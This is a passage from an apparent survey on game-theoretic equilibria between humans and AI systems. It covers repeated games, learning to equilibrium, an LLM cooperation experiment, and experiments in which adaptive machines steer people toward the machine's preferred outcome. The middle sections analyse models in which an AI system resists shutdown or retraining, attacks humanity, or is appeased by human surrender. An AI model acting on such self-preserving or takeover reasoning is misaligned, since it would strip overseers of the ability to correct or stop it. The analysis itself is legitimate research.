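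A punishment that benefits the victim avoids this problem. Suppose that after a defection the offender must cooperate for one round while the victim defects, and then both return to cooperating. The victim gets 5 in that round, so does not want to cancel the punishment. At δ = 0.8, an offender who defects and then does this penance expects 14.6, less than the 15 from steady cooperation. Refusing penance for a round only postpones it and lowers the offender's expected total from 12 to 10.6. This punishment works for any δ of at least 2/3. Two CAPRI players repair an accident this way.

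Whether renegotiation is a danger depends on who is playing. A language model may forgive a player who apologizes in the prompt, which weakens any threat the model has made. A fixed program will carry out its threat unless its owner rewrites it. This makes grim trigger more credible from a program than from a person, but a single mistake also leads to permanent punishment.

### Players who make mistakes

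Real players don't find exact best responses, and two weaker concepts allow for this. One is the approximate, or ε-Nash, equilibrium, in which neither side can gain more than a small amount ε by changing strategy. At δ = 0.6, two tit-for-tat players are not in exact equilibrium, but switching to the best alternative raises a player's expected total only from 7.5 to 7.8. Players who wouldn't switch for so small a gain could both keep playing tit-for-tat.

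Approximate equilibrium can also sustain cooperation in a game with a known end. Two grim-trigger players in a ten-round game earn 30 each. Either could earn at most 32, by defecting in the last round, a gain of 0.2 per round. If both ignore gains of that size, neither defects in round ten, so the backward reasoning that would end cooperation in earlier rounds never starts.

Quantal response equilibrium, introduced by Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey in 1995, describes the mistakes themselves. Players choose better options more often but not always, and each responds to the other's actual behaviour, mistakes included. In the usual version, the chance of choosing an option is proportional to e raised to λ times its expected payoff, where λ measures precision. At λ = 0 choices are random, and as λ grows, play approaches a Nash equilibrium. In a single prisoner's dilemma, defection earns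 1 + p more than cooperation if the other side cooperates with probability p. In equilibrium, then,

p = 1/(1 + e^(λ(1 + p)))

This gives cooperation in about 23% of games at λ = 1 and 4% at λ = 3.

When applied to whole strategies, quantal response equilibrium can rule out a hostile relationship that Nash equilibrium allows. Suppose each side chooses at the outset between tit-for-tat and unconditional defection, with δ = 0.8. Both choosing tit-for-tat and both choosing defection are Nash equilibria. But if the other side picks tit-for-tat with probability q, tit-for-tat has an advantage of 7q − 1 points over defection, which is positive when q exceeds 1/7. At λ = 1, mistakes are frequent enough to push q past that level, and the only quantal response equilibrium has both sides choosing tit-for-tat more than 99% of the time. At λ = 5, mistakes are rare, and there is again an equilibrium in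 which both choose defection about 99% of the time. Some carelessness can therefore help players escape mutual defection. This assumes that mistakes occur only in the choice of strategy. Mistakes in individual rounds would set off long feuds between tit-for-tat players.

### Whether learning leads to equilibrium

*Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium* (Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer, 1993) gives the classic explanation of how two players who know little about each other could come to play an equilibrium. Each player starts with beliefs about the other's strategy, updates them by Bayes' rule after every round, and always plays an exact best response to them. If each player's beliefs also contain a "grain of truth", meaning that they give some positive probability to the other's actual strategy, both players come to predict the actual course of play accurately, and their behaviour comes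 close to that of some Nash equilibrium of the repeated game.

The grain of truth condition means that no player assigns zero probability to anything that can actually happen. A translator who is certain that the agent plays either tit-for-tat or grim trigger violates it if the agent in fact defects in every tenth round, whatever the translator does. Bayes' rule doesn't define how to update beliefs after an event that had zero probability. If the agent does play tit-for-tat, the translator may never learn which of the two strategies it is using, but convergence requires only correct forecasts of what happens.

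As Kang recounts, John Nachbar showed in 1997 and 2005 that players generally can't both learn and respond perfectly after every conceivable history. Thomas Norman avoided this problem in 2022 by requiring accurate forecasts and good responses only along the path of play. His result excludes a class of games with especially adversarial payoffs, but that class doesn't include the prisoner's dilemma.

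Kang extends this line of work to AI agents that don't compute exact best responses. Such an agent draws one hypothesis about the other side from its current beliefs and plays a best response as if that hypothesis were certain. An agent that is 90% sure of tit-for-tat and 10% sure of unconditional defection will respond to the wrong strategy about one time in ten. With payoffs scaled to lie between 0 and 1, Kang proves that the expected loss is at most the probability that two independent draws from the agent's beliefs differ, which in this example is 1 − 0.9² − 0.1² = 0.18. At 99% confidence, the bound falls to about 0.02.

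By the theorem, if every agent plays this way, their play almost surely becomes and remains arbitrarily close to that of an approximate Nash equilibrium. This requires that each agent considers a finite set of strategies that includes the other's true one, that play eventually rules out every alternative that would call for a different response, and that each agent carries out the plan it has chosen. Kang argues that two learners can settle down even while each is trying to predict the other, because a learning rule is itself a fixed strategy that specifies what the learner will do after every history. This is correct, but it means each agent's set must include the other's entire learning rule, which is a strong assumption.

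An agent that predicts only the next move and responds to it also settles into an equilibrium, but one of the stage game. In the prisoner's dilemma, that equilibrium is mutual defection.

Kang tested these predictions by having two copies of Qwen 3.5-27B, a small open model, play each other in five games. Each match lasted at least 200 rounds, with a 0.75 chance of continuing after the 200th round and each later one. Kang ran 20 matches per condition. The model chose its moves in one of three ways: directly, with its reasoning switched off; by predicting the other copy's next move and responding to it; or by the sampling procedure. When any equilibrium action counted as success, all three methods scored 100% in rounds 190 to 200, except that the direct method scored 0% in the product-quality game.

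The harder test was to follow one particular cooperative pattern. The prompt described the pattern and told the model to expect the other side to follow it. With known payoffs, the two simpler methods scored 0% in every game. The sampling procedure did far better, even when the model had to infer the payoffs from noisy private observations:

| Game | The difficulty | Sampling, payoffs known | Sampling, payoffs unknown |
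| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Battle of the sexes | Both want to match, but each prefers a different match | 100% | 78.6% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | Each gains by defecting | 99.5% | 72.7% |
| Promotions | Two sellers do best by taking turns to discount, but each is tempted to discount every time | 100% | 75.9% |
| Samaritan | The helper prefers to help even a recipient who shirks | 99.5% | 79.1% |
| Lemons | The seller gains by supplying poor quality, so the buyer stays away | 100% | 75.0% |

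With unknown payoffs, the simpler methods reached at most 15% in any game.

These results support the distinction between planning one move ahead and planning for the whole relationship. They are weaker evidence that ordinary models find cooperative equilibria by themselves. In the sampling condition, the model only named the strategy it thought it was facing, and a separate program simulated the possible replies and picked the best. The prompt also specified which equilibrium to expect. The score counts actions, so a run of mutual cooperation would pass even if neither copy would have punished a defection.

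No person took part, and the theorem covers a human-AI pair only if the person meets its conditions as well. The person must not have ruled out what the AI system actually does, must learn from its moves roughly as Bayes' rule prescribes, and must eventually plan close to optimally for the rest of the relationship. Anwar and Georgalos found that people often fail to carry out their threats, so people's stated plans are a poor guide to their strategies. The AI system's rule must also stay the same, and it doesn't if the developer releases a new version halfway through. The theorem describes what happens eventually, but a game with δ = 0.8 lasts five rounds on average. Long collaborations with one unchanging system come closest to meeting the theorem's assumptions.

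### Mutual attack and the case for trade

*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) applies the same theory to advanced AI systems that could threaten humanity. It treats humanity as one player and an AI system of roughly human ability, with goals of its own, as the other. Each player can ignore the other or attack it, where attacking means trying to destroy or permanently disempower it. If only one attacks, the attacker gets 5,000 and the other gets 0. If both attack, each gets 1,000, and if neither does, each gets 3,000. These are the payoffs in the running example multiplied by 1,000, so mutual attack is the only Nash equilibrium.

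Their reasons for these payoffs are partly legal. Under current law an AI system is its developer's property, and a developer gains by shutting down or retraining a system whose goals differ from its own. A system that has been shut down or retrained can't achieve its original goals, so it gains by resisting, and governments would side with the owner. Repeating the game helped the translator and the agent, but it doesn't help here. Grim trigger could sustain peace if the victim could strike back in the next round, but a successful attack leaves nobody to retaliate.

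Salib and Goldstein first consider giving AI systems basic protections, such as a right not to be deleted, while still letting humans make them work almost entirely for human ends. In their example, the only equilibrium is then one in which the system obeys, with payoffs of 1,500 for the system and 3,500 for humans. This outcome is peaceful but lopsided. Humans would be less safe if they became kinder, because a system they left alone would get 5,000 by attacking and only 3,000 by keeping the peace.

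The arrangement is also fragile. Humans have to give up at least 1,000 to make obedience worthwhile and still keep at least 3,000. If a one-sided attack is worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, no transfer meets both conditions. Humans also can't easily make a credible promise of such rights, because every improvement for the AI system leaves humans worse off. If humans expect the system to grow stronger, they have a reason to attack before that happens.

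Their own proposal is to let AI systems make contracts, own property and sue for damages. No court could enforce a contract not to destroy humanity, since a breach would leave no one to sue. But courts can enforce ordinary bargains, such as computing power in exchange for a medical discovery, and both sides gain from each one. Continued trade therefore gives both sides something to lose from an attack. Suppose that peace is worth 3,000 plus v for every round of trade, and that an attack ends all trade. Peace is then a best response to peace if 3,000 + v/(1 − δ) is at least 5,000. This requires trade worth at least 20 per round when δ = 0.99, and at least 400 when δ = 0.8.

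Salib and Goldstein write that cooperation could become the dominant strategy. The sum above supports only the weaker claim that trade of this kind adds a peaceful equilibrium without removing the violent one. A player who expects an attack still does better by attacking, getting 1,000 instead of 0. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) also finds two equilibria, by a different argument. If an AI system would gain less from a takeover than from peace, it cooperates with humans who trust it, but in the second equilibrium both sides strike because each expects the other to.

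Which of the two they reach depends on trust, and Goldstein gives reasons to expect little of it in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*. AI capabilities are hard to measure and AI systems are hard to interpret, so each side may misjudge its chances in a fight. Sudden gains in capability would also make it hard for either side to guarantee that the current terms will last. A likely shift in power acts like a low δ in the formula, since trade that may soon end is worth little.

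Treating humanity as one player hides another problem, which Salib and Goldstein partly acknowledge. The company that shuts down an AI system keeps the benefits, while the risk of retaliation falls on everyone, so a company might attack even when peace is better for humans as a whole. The argument also assumes that AI systems want something from people. Salib and Goldstein set aside systems so powerful that they need nothing. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, replies that trade stops protecting people as AI stops needing them.

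### The case for surrendering first

If peace and war are both equilibria, one side might try to bring about peace by moving first. *War or peace between humanity and artificial intelligence* (Totschnig, 2025) considers a case where humanity and an AI system could each eliminate the other, and argues that trying to control the system might provoke the war that control is meant to prevent. According to *The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem* (Mossakowski and Grass, 2026), Totschnig models this as an assurance game, in which each side gains more from mutual cooperation than from dominating the other. In this model, humanity's best option is to surrender before the AI system moves, as long as the probability that the system has cooperative motives is above a fairly moderate threshold.

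Moving first matters because it can remove the other side's fear of attack. Suppose mutual cooperation is worth 4 to each side, mutual attack is worth 1 to each, and a one-sided attack is worth 3 to the attacker and 0 to the victim. If both sides choose at once, humans should cooperate only if they think the AI system will do so with a probability of at least 1/2. Even a system with these payoffs might attack out of fear. If humans visibly surrender first, such a system has nothing to fear and prefers the 4 from cooperating to the 3 from attacking. But the system may have other payoffs and want to dominate. If p is the probability that it doesn't, surrender has an expected value of 4p for humans. War is worth 1, so surrender is better if p is above 1/4.

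The threshold depends heavily on the alternative to surrender. If humans could win with a first strike, attacking would be worth 3 and p would have to exceed 3/4. If the AI system has the payoffs that Salib and Goldstein assume, it attacks whatever humans do, and surrender is the worst move. The recommendation rests on a judgement about the system's motives, which humans would have to make before seeing how it behaves with power and couldn't reverse afterwards.

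Mossakowski and Grass object that the model is too static because it offers only attack and surrender, gives each side a single turn, and overlooks what people could do to show a developing AI system that they are willing to cooperate. They prefer to extend a system's autonomy in stages, so that failures come early, while its capabilities are limited and recovery is easier. In repeated-game terms, small steps let people punish a betrayal by withholding the next step, which they cannot do after a single irreversible choice. The threat works only while people can still stop, so it is weakest at the last step, when there is nothing left to withhold.

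## Leader and follower: outcomes that depend on who adapts

In Totschnig's model, surrendering first could help humans only because the AI system sees the surrender before it chooses. The economist Heinrich von Stackelberg analysed this kind of sequential choice in 1934. In a Stackelberg equilibrium, a leader chooses first, knowing that the follower will respond in the way that is best for itself.

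Leading with a single action doesn't help in a one-round prisoner's dilemma. If the translator moves first, the agent will defect whatever the translator does, so the translator does best to defect too, and each gets 1. A leader can do better by committing to a policy, a rule that bases its action on the other side's. Suppose the agent commits to defect if the translator defects, and to cooperate with probability p if the translator cooperates. The translator gets 3p by cooperating and 1 by defecting, so it does better by cooperating if p is above 1/3. If the agent sets p just above 1/3, it earns 5 − 2p, or about 4.33, and the translator earns about 1.

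When a leader commits to a policy and the follower plays its best response, the result is a reverse Stackelberg equilibrium. Extortion works on the same principle over many rounds.

### Five outcomes of one game

Many dealings between people and machines involve amounts, such as how hard to steer or how much force to apply, and not a choice between two actions. Chasnov, Ratliff and Burden (2023), in *Human adaptation to adaptive machines converges to game-theoretic equilibria*, built a game of this kind and had people play it against adaptive programs. A journal version, Chasnov, Ratliff and Burden (2025), followed in *Scientific Reports*. The human picks a number h, the machine picks a number m, and each side tries to keep its own cost low:

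human's cost = h²/2 + 7m²/30 − hm/3 + 2h/15 − 22m/75 + 12/125

machine's cost = m²/2 + h² − hm

The human's cost is zero at h = 0.1 and m = 0.7, and the machine's is zero at h = 0 and m = 0. They can't both reach their best outcomes, but their interests aren't directly opposed.

If m is fixed, the human's best response is h = m/3 − 2/15, and if h is fixed, the machine's is m = h. Both hold only at h = m = −0.2, which is the Nash equilibrium.

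In a human-led Stackelberg equilibrium, the human minimises their cost knowing that the machine will respond with m = h. Substituting h for m turns the human's cost into 2h²/5 − 4h/25 + 12/125, which is lowest at h = 0.2. If the machine leads with a single action instead, it substitutes the human's response, h = m/3 − 2/15, into its own cost and chooses m = −0.08.

A consistent conjectural variations equilibrium has no single leader. Each side has a conjecture about the other's policy and chooses the policy that is best if the conjecture is true, and both conjectures turn out to be true. Suppose m changes by L_M for each unit change in h, and h changes by L_H for each unit change in m. The conditions are

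(change in human's cost per unit of h) + L_M × (change in human's cost per unit of m) = 0

(change in machine's cost per unit of m) + L_H × (change in machine's cost per unit of h) = 0

Each condition must hold along the whole of that side's policy line. In this game, the conditions give L_H = (7L_M − 5)/(5L_M − 15) and L_M = (1 − 2L_H)/(1 − L_H), which combine into 2L_M² + L_M − 5 = 0. The solutions are L_M ≈ 1.35 and L_M ≈ −1.85. Only the first is stable if the machine keeps revising its policy to suit the human's latest one.

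In a machine-led reverse Stackelberg equilibrium, the machine picks the policy that minimises its own cost once the human has responded as well as possible. Suppose the policy is m = Lh. The human's cost is then

(1/2 + 7L²/30 − L/3)h² + (2/15 − 22L/75)h + 12/125

At L = 5/11, the middle term disappears, and the human does best at h = 0. The machine then plays m = 0 and reaches its own optimum.

These are the actions and costs in each case:

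| Outcome | h | m | Human's cost | Machine's cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nash | −0.2 | −0.2 | 0.144 | 0.020 |
| Human-led Stackelberg | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.080 | 0.020 |
| Machine-led Stackelberg | −0.16 | −0.08 | 0.108 | 0.016 |
| Conjectural | 0.276 | 0.373 | 0.060 | 0.043 |
| Machine-led reverse Stackelberg | 0 | 0 | 0.096 | 0 |

The Nash point is the worst of the five for the human. The human does better even when the machine steers them to its own optimum, though not as well as when the human leads.

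### Three machines that adapt in different ways

Chasnov and colleagues recruited 20 people online for each of three experiments. Participants set h by moving a mouse or a finger across the screen, and watched a rectangle whose height represented their cost. Their only instruction was to keep the rectangle as small as possible. They could not see m and did not know the machine's cost.

In the first experiment, the machine used gradient descent, which means repeatedly taking a small step in the direction that lowers cost. With these costs, each step moved m a fraction α of the way towards h, and the machine took 60 steps a second. Each person played 14 trials of 40 seconds, two for each of seven values of α between 0 and 1. At α = 0, the program held m at −0.2, and people settled near −0.2, the Nash point. At α = 1, the machine copied h immediately, and people settled near 0.2, the human-led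 Stackelberg point. Intermediate speeds gave results in between. Because m was fixed at α = 0, the Nash result shows that people can find their best response to a fixed number, but not that a person and a learning machine find the Nash point together.

The second machine modelled the human. It played m = Lh for a 20-second trial, then added a small constant to the policy for another trial. It estimated the human's policy by dividing the change in h by the change in m, then adopted its best response to that estimate. It repeated this ten times, starting from L = 1. In theory, L then rises to 1.17, 1.26 and 1.30, approaching 1.35. By the end, both players' policies were statistically indistinguishable from the conjectural equilibrium. Their actions had moved towards it but still fell significantly short.

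Modelling the human raises the machine's predicted cost from 0.020 at the start to 0.030 after one revision and 0.043 in the end, while the human's falls from 0.080 to 0.060. Each revision is the best response to the human's current policy, but the machine's calculation doesn't account for the human changing policy in turn.

The third machine avoided this mistake without modelling the human. It tried one value of L for a trial and a slightly different one for the next, then moved L in the direction that gave it the lower cost. That cost already included the effect of people's adjustments. Over ten such pairs of trials, people's actions moved from the human-led Stackelberg point towards the machine's optimum at 0. An action near 0 was still about the best they could choose against the policy they faced. The machine did need to know its own optimum, because its designers had made every policy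 it tried pass through that point.

In this third experiment, the final actions didn't differ significantly from the machine's optimum, but the final policies differed from the predicted ones. Chasnov and colleagues report 19 degrees of freedom for every test, which fits 20 people, but the t-values and P-values they list for this experiment fit about ten observations. With so few, the test could easily miss a real gap between the final actions and the optimum. The repetitions are stronger evidence of steering. The machine also succeeded when it started from L = 0, when the designers moved its optimum to other points on a small grid, and when another 20 people played with differently shaped cost functions.

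In these games, people only moved a cursor for 10 to 14 minutes. *Model predictive game control for personalized and targeted interactive assistance* describes 20 people working with an assistive robot in 120-second trials, where the estimate of a typical participant's cost function took about 20 seconds to settle. Trials in the second and third cursor experiments lasted only that long, so some people may have still been adjusting when a trial ended. A more important limitation is that m was hidden, so participants couldn't learn that the machine had a goal or judge whether that goal was fair. We therefore can't tell from these experiments whether people would resist steering that they noticed.

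### Speed matters only if people sense the response

If both sides follow their own gradients, changing their speeds doesn't change where play can settle. The human, like the machine, would take small steps, each in the direction that would lower the human's cost if m stayed fixed. Play stops when each side's cost has zero slope with respect to its own number. *Convergence Analysis of Gradient-Based Learning with Non-Uniform Learning Rates* (2019) defines the resting points of such learning by this condition, which doesn't include the learning rates. A faster machine may change the route, or whether play converges at all, but the only resting point in Chasnov and colleagues' game would still be −0.2.

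Their participants could not learn in this way, because they had no means of holding m fixed. They moved the cursor and watched the rectangle, and by the time they had judged the result, the machine had moved as well. Suppose the machine has covered a share s of the human's movement by then. The person therefore senses the direct effect of changing h plus s times the effect of changing m. If m has caught up with h by the time play settles, this combined effect is zero at

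h = (22s − 10)/(50 + 10s)

| Share of the response sensed (s) | Where play settles (h = m) | Human's cost | Machine's cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | −0.2 | 0.144 | 0.020 |
| 0.25 | −0.086 | 0.113 | 0.004 |
| 5/11 | 0 | 0.096 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 0.113 | 0.083 | 0.006 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.080 | 0.020 |

At α = 0.003, the machine covers about 16% of the distance in a second, and at α = 0.1 it covers more than 99%. Whether a machine counts as fast depends on how long the person waits after each movement. Someone who waited long enough could sense the full response and act as leader even against a slow machine.

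The middle row has the same 5/11 as the reverse Stackelberg policy because a person who senses m changing by 5/11 for each unit of h faces the same choice in both cases. A machine that lagged by the right amount would reach its own optimum without designing a policy.

Isa, Wu and colleagues (2024) found a very similar pattern in *Effect of Adaptation Rate and Cost Display in a Human-AI Interaction Game*. They tested five adaptation rates (0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.1 and 1) in 25-second trials, in versions where each side controlled one or two numbers, with 30 people per version. Participants tried to keep a circle small. In the main version, play again shifted from near the Nash point to near the human-led Stackelberg point as the AI adapted faster, and people's costs fell. The AI's cost was lowest at the middle rate, 0.01, where it came close to zero. The AI's optimum in this game was exactly halfway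 between the two equilibria, so play passed near it as it shifted from one to the other. The advantage of a middle rate depends on that layout and may not appear in other games.

Isa and colleagues also simulated a person who tries a small movement in each of two opposite directions, waits for the AI to take ten steps after each, and then moves in the direction that gave the better result. When the person controlled 64 numbers and the AI controlled 128, play reached the Nash point if the AI adapted slowly and the Stackelberg point if it adapted quickly. Sensing the AI's response is therefore enough to produce this shift, even if the person doesn't know there is another player.

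Another 30 participants saw a seven-by-seven grid of shaded dots around the cursor instead of the circle. Each dot showed the cost of moving there if the AI's current action stayed the same, which is the s = 0 information that earlier participants lacked. Play moved back towards the Nash point, and at the middle rate people's costs rose. The dots showed accurate costs for the AI's current action, which misled people about what would happen after they moved. A fast AI made this mismatch obvious, and people may then have relied more on the colour under the cursor.

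However, the comparison is flawed because the program took 60 samples a second with the circle and 24 with the grid. If the AI updated once per sample, as the published algorithm implies, it adapted more slowly with the grid. At a rate of 0.01, it would have covered 21% of the distance in a second instead of 45%. Slower adaptation alone would have moved play towards the Nash equilibrium, so part of the effect may not come from the display.

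For comparison, Braun, Ortega and Wolpert (2009), in *Nash Equilibria in Multi-Agent Motor Interactions*, had people play physical versions of the prisoner's dilemma and a rope-pulling game. Two players mostly reached Nash solutions, while one person playing both roles, one with each hand, found cooperative solutions. Neither of the two players became the leader, which may be because people adapt at roughly similar speeds.

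### The slower side leads

Machines that adapt to people already set prices, sort mail and assess loans. In *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?*, Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues (2021) studied what happens when people affected by such systems change their behaviour to get a better result, for example by opening credit cards to raise a credit score. Earlier work treated the organisation running the system as the leader and those people as followers. Zrnic and colleagues argue that which side leads depends on how often each side updates.

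If a spam filter stays the same for months, spammers can work out which emails get past it, so the filter's designers should choose it with that response in mind. In this case the designers are the leaders. If the filter retrains every few hours and spammers change their emails once a week, a spammer's results depend on the retrained filter. The spammers should then choose the emails that lead to the retrained filter that favours them most, which makes them the leaders. Zrnic and colleagues cite a report of ride-share drivers who took advantage of a pricing algorithm's quick reaction. The drivers logged out together, waited for the algorithm to raise fares in response to the shortage, and then logged back in.

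They prove that when the organisation adapts much more slowly than people do, it can find the Stackelberg equilibrium in which it leads by trial and error, provided its loss after people respond is a convex (bowl-shaped) function of its rule. The guaranteed bound on its average excess loss falls in inverse proportion to the fourth root of the number of updates, so halving the bound takes 16 times as many updates. When the organisation adapts much faster, both sides' average losses converge to those of the equilibrium in which people lead. Both results assume that people collectively learn to do about as well as they would have done with the best fixed choice.

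Leading isn't always an advantage over following. In a zero-sum game, where one side's gain is the other's loss, following is never worse. More surprisingly, both sides can prefer the same leader. Suppose a bank uses linear regression to predict how well applicants will do, and applicants can shift their reported features by a distance of up to 2. If the true relationship between features and outcome has strength 1, the results are as follows:

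| Who leads | Applicants' shift | Applicants' gain | Bank's extra loss from the shift |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bank | 2 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Applicants | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

Against a fixed model, applicants shift their features as far as they can, and a bank that expects this gives the features less weight from the start. Against a model that retrains quickly, a larger shift would lead the bank to give the features less weight, so applicants hold back, and both sides gain. If applicants can shift by no more than 1, the result is the same whichever side adapts to the other. Zrnic and colleagues confirmed the pattern for logistic regression in simulations of up to 50,000 updates by the slower side, but they did not test it on people.

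In Chasnov and colleagues' game, by contrast, each side does better as leader. The human's loss is 0.080 as leader and 0.108 as follower, and the machine's is 0.016 and 0.020. The leader is the side that adapts more slowly, so if both could choose their speed, each might wait for the other to adjust.

The third machine became the leader by working at two speeds. Its action followed the cursor almost instantly, which on its own would have made the human the leader. But its policy changed only once every two trials, or 40 seconds of play. People had time to adapt to each policy before the next one came, so the machine, as the slower side, led in the choice of policies.

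Payoffs alone can make a person the follower. In *Belief over Reward in Human and AI Competition*, Griessinger, Coricelli and Khamassi had 76 people play two blocks of 100 rounds against learning algorithms. In equilibrium, both players choose at random with particular probabilities, and the two roles earn the same. In the easier role, the action with the highest possible payoff was also the one to choose most often in equilibrium. In the harder role, it was the one to choose least often. People in the easier role earned more, and only their play changed with the sophistication of the algorithm they faced. Griessinger and colleagues call this a leader-follower dynamic, although neither side moved first or adapted more slowly by design.

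### Whether these outcomes are Nash equilibria

If strategies are single numbers, the Nash point is the only one where neither player can lower their own cost by changing their number alone. At the human-led Stackelberg point, the person could cut their cost from 0.080 to 0.044 by moving h to −0.067 if m stayed at 0.2. The person keeps h at 0.2 because m would change in response.

A machine that always copies h isn't choosing a number, though. Its strategy is the policy m = h, and a fair test has to compare it with other policies:

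| Outcome | Nash with single numbers? | Nash with policies? | Needs binding commitment? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human-led Stackelberg | No | Yes, if the machine has a policy | No, if the machine can respond to every move |
| Machine-led Stackelberg | No | Yes, if the human has a policy | No, if the human can respond to every move |
| Conjectural | No | Yes, if both have policies | No, for small departures |
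| Reverse Stackelberg in the cost game | No | Yes, if the machine has a policy | Yes, if the machine could reconsider |
| Reverse Stackelberg in the prisoner's dilemma | No | No | Yes |

If the machine uses the policy m = h, the human's best choice is 0.2, and no other policy gives the machine a lower cost when the human plays 0.2. The two strategies are therefore in Nash equilibrium. Copying h would also be the machine's best response to any other h, so the equilibrium is subgame perfect and doesn't depend on an empty threat. The same reasoning applies to the machine-led case if the human has the policy. Without a human policy, the machine would have to commit to m = −0.08, because once the human has settled on −0.16, the machine could lower its cost by also moving to −0.16.

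In the conjectural equilibrium, both sides have policies, and the outcome is where the two policy lines cross. Chasnov (2024), in *Dynamics of Multi-Agent Learning Under Bounded Rationality*, argues that this is a Nash equilibrium in the space of conjectures, meaning that neither side can gain by adopting a different belief about how the other responds and acting on it. But Chasnov also finds a continuous range of Nash equilibria in that space, most of which are not conjectural equilibria because they rest on conjectures that don't match the other side's policy.

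In the cost game, almost any pair of numbers can be made an equilibrium. Along any straight line, each side's cost falls to a single lowest point and then rises, so we can tilt the machine's line to put the human's lowest point at the chosen pair, and tilt the human's line to do the same for the machine. This works even for the human's own optimum. If the human could commit to h = 1.2m − 0.74, the machine's best response would be m = 0.7, which would bring h to 0.1, the human's cost to zero and the machine's cost to 0.185. Chasnov and colleagues' participants couldn't have tried this, because they couldn't see m.

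So if policies are allowed, these outcomes are Nash equilibria, but so many other outcomes also qualify that the claim has almost no content, much as with the folk theorem for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Prediction therefore requires other conditions. The conjectural equilibrium adds the condition that each side's policy must also be the best response to small departures by the other. Only two possibilities meet this condition, and only one of them is stable.

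The reverse Stackelberg outcome passes the Nash test but fails this stricter one. With the policy m = 5h/11 and the human at 0, the machine already has its lowest possible cost and can't gain from any change. But if the person moves to 0.2 and stays there, the policy sets m at 0.091 and the machine's cost is 0.026. Copying the person would lower that to 0.020. It would also bring the person's cost to 0.080, down from 0.096 at the machine's optimum, so a person who expected the machine to switch to copying would have reason to stay at 0.2. In the experiment the machine couldn't switch, because the program kept its policy fixed throughout each trial. Keeping the policy would have raised its cost by only about 0.006, so a developer who wanted to steer people might find the commitment easy to keep.

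In the prisoner's dilemma at the start of this section, the agent's policy isn't part of a Nash equilibrium even when policies are allowed. The agent earns 4.33 while the translator cooperates, but it would earn 5 by always defecting. It can gain by switching because, unlike the machine in the cost game, it hasn't reached its own best outcome. Like an extorter, it therefore needs something outside the game to hold it to its policy.

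## Equilibria that rest on shared signals, absence of regret or untested beliefs

An outside signal can also help two players coordinate without binding either of them. At a junction with traffic lights, a driver with a green light goes because the other driver has a red one and will almost certainly stop, and neither would gain by ignoring the lights. The mathematician Robert Aumann described this kind of arrangement, called a correlated equilibrium, in 1974. A device outside the game sends each player a signal, and each does best to act on it as long as the other does too.

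### Signals that each side sees only in part

Suppose the translator and the agent disagree about how to render a key term. Each can insist on its own choice or give way. If both insist, the document uses two terms and the client rejects it. If both give way, they find a compromise. Game theorists call this game chicken:

| | Agent gives way | Agent insists |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Translator gives way | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
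| Translator insists | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

In two of the game's Nash equilibria, one side insists and the other gives way. In the third, each side gives way with probability 2/3. Against a player who does this, giving way earns 6 × 2/3 + 2 × 1/3 and insisting earns 7 × 2/3. Both equal about 4.67, so neither side gains by changing.

Now suppose a mediator draws one of three cards with equal probability. On one card both sides give way, on another only the translator insists, and on the third only the agent insists. The mediator tells each side only its own instruction. A side told to insist knows that the other will give way, so it gets 7 by obeying and 6 by disobeying. A side told to give way knows only that the other is equally likely to give way or insist, so it expects 4 by obeying and 3.5 by insisting. Both therefore obey, and each averages 5.

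Battigalli (2026), in *Non-Nash Probabilistic Equilibria*, works through the same numbers and notes that no mixture of Nash equilibria gives this result. This is because the two sides' average payoffs add up to 10 here and to at most 9.33 in any Nash equilibrium. If the mediator draws the compromise card half the time and each of the others a quarter of the time, each side averages 5.25, the most a fair device can achieve in this game.

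The scheme depends on secrecy. If both sides could see the compromise card, each would know the other was about to give way, and each would insist. When everyone sees the same signal, whatever they do next has to be a Nash equilibrium even without the signal. Battigalli's example of a public signal is a couple who go to the stadium if the weather is good and to the ballet if it is bad. Each prefers a different outing but would rather go together than alone. Letting the weather decide divides the favourite outings fairly, but going to either one together would be an equilibrium without it.

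Mossakowski and Grass suggest that social norms, scientific risk models and publicly negotiated constitutions could act as shared signals between humans and advanced AI systems. These would create shared expectations without either side giving the other orders. Mossakowski and Grass leave open whether stable equilibria would result.

Because these signals are public, they can achieve less than the mediator's cards. In a one-off encounter, a constitution can only help the two sides choose among Nash equilibria. In Salib and Goldstein's model with trade, peace and war are both equilibria, so a public text that led each side to expect peace could make peace the outcome. But in a one-round prisoner's dilemma, a signal is useless because defecting gives each player a higher payoff whatever the signal is.

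Private signals could do more than public ones, but it may be hard to keep them private from whoever runs the AI system. For example, a translator who can read the agent's instructions and sees that it will give way will insist on getting their own way. By contrast, if training an AI system on a constitution changes what the system prefers, the constitution has changed the payoffs, and its effect no longer depends on coordination.

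A pair that meets often may not need a mediator. Suppose both sides give way in every round, but if one side insists, it must give way in every later round while the other insists. This is an equilibrium whenever δ is at least 1/5, and each side's average payoff is 6.

Every correlated equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of a larger game that begins with the device sending its signals. A strategy in that game is a rule for responding to each possible signal. If both sides follow their signals, neither can gain by switching to another rule.

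### Learning without regret

Play can also become correlated without a mediator, when two learners react to each other's past moves. One way to judge a learner is by its regret:

regret = (the most that any single action, played in every round, would have earned against the other side's actual moves) − (what the player actually earned)

A strategy is no-regret if its average regret shrinks to zero over time, whatever the other side does. Fudenberg and Levine (2009) call this property universal consistency in *Learning and Equilibrium* and credit James Hannan and David Blackwell with first proving in the 1950s that such strategies exist.

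A no-regret strategy can earn much less than cooperation would, because regret is calculated as if the other side's moves would have stayed the same. Suppose the translator plays a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 and always cooperates with a tit-for-tat agent, so each earns 3 per round. Defecting against the same moves would have earned 5, so the translator's regret is 2 per round, even though the agent would have retaliated against a real defection. Against any opponent, each round of cooperation adds at least 1 to a player's regret about not having always defected, so a no-regret learner must end up defecting almost all the time. Against tit-for-tat, it then averages about 1 per round and has almost no regret.

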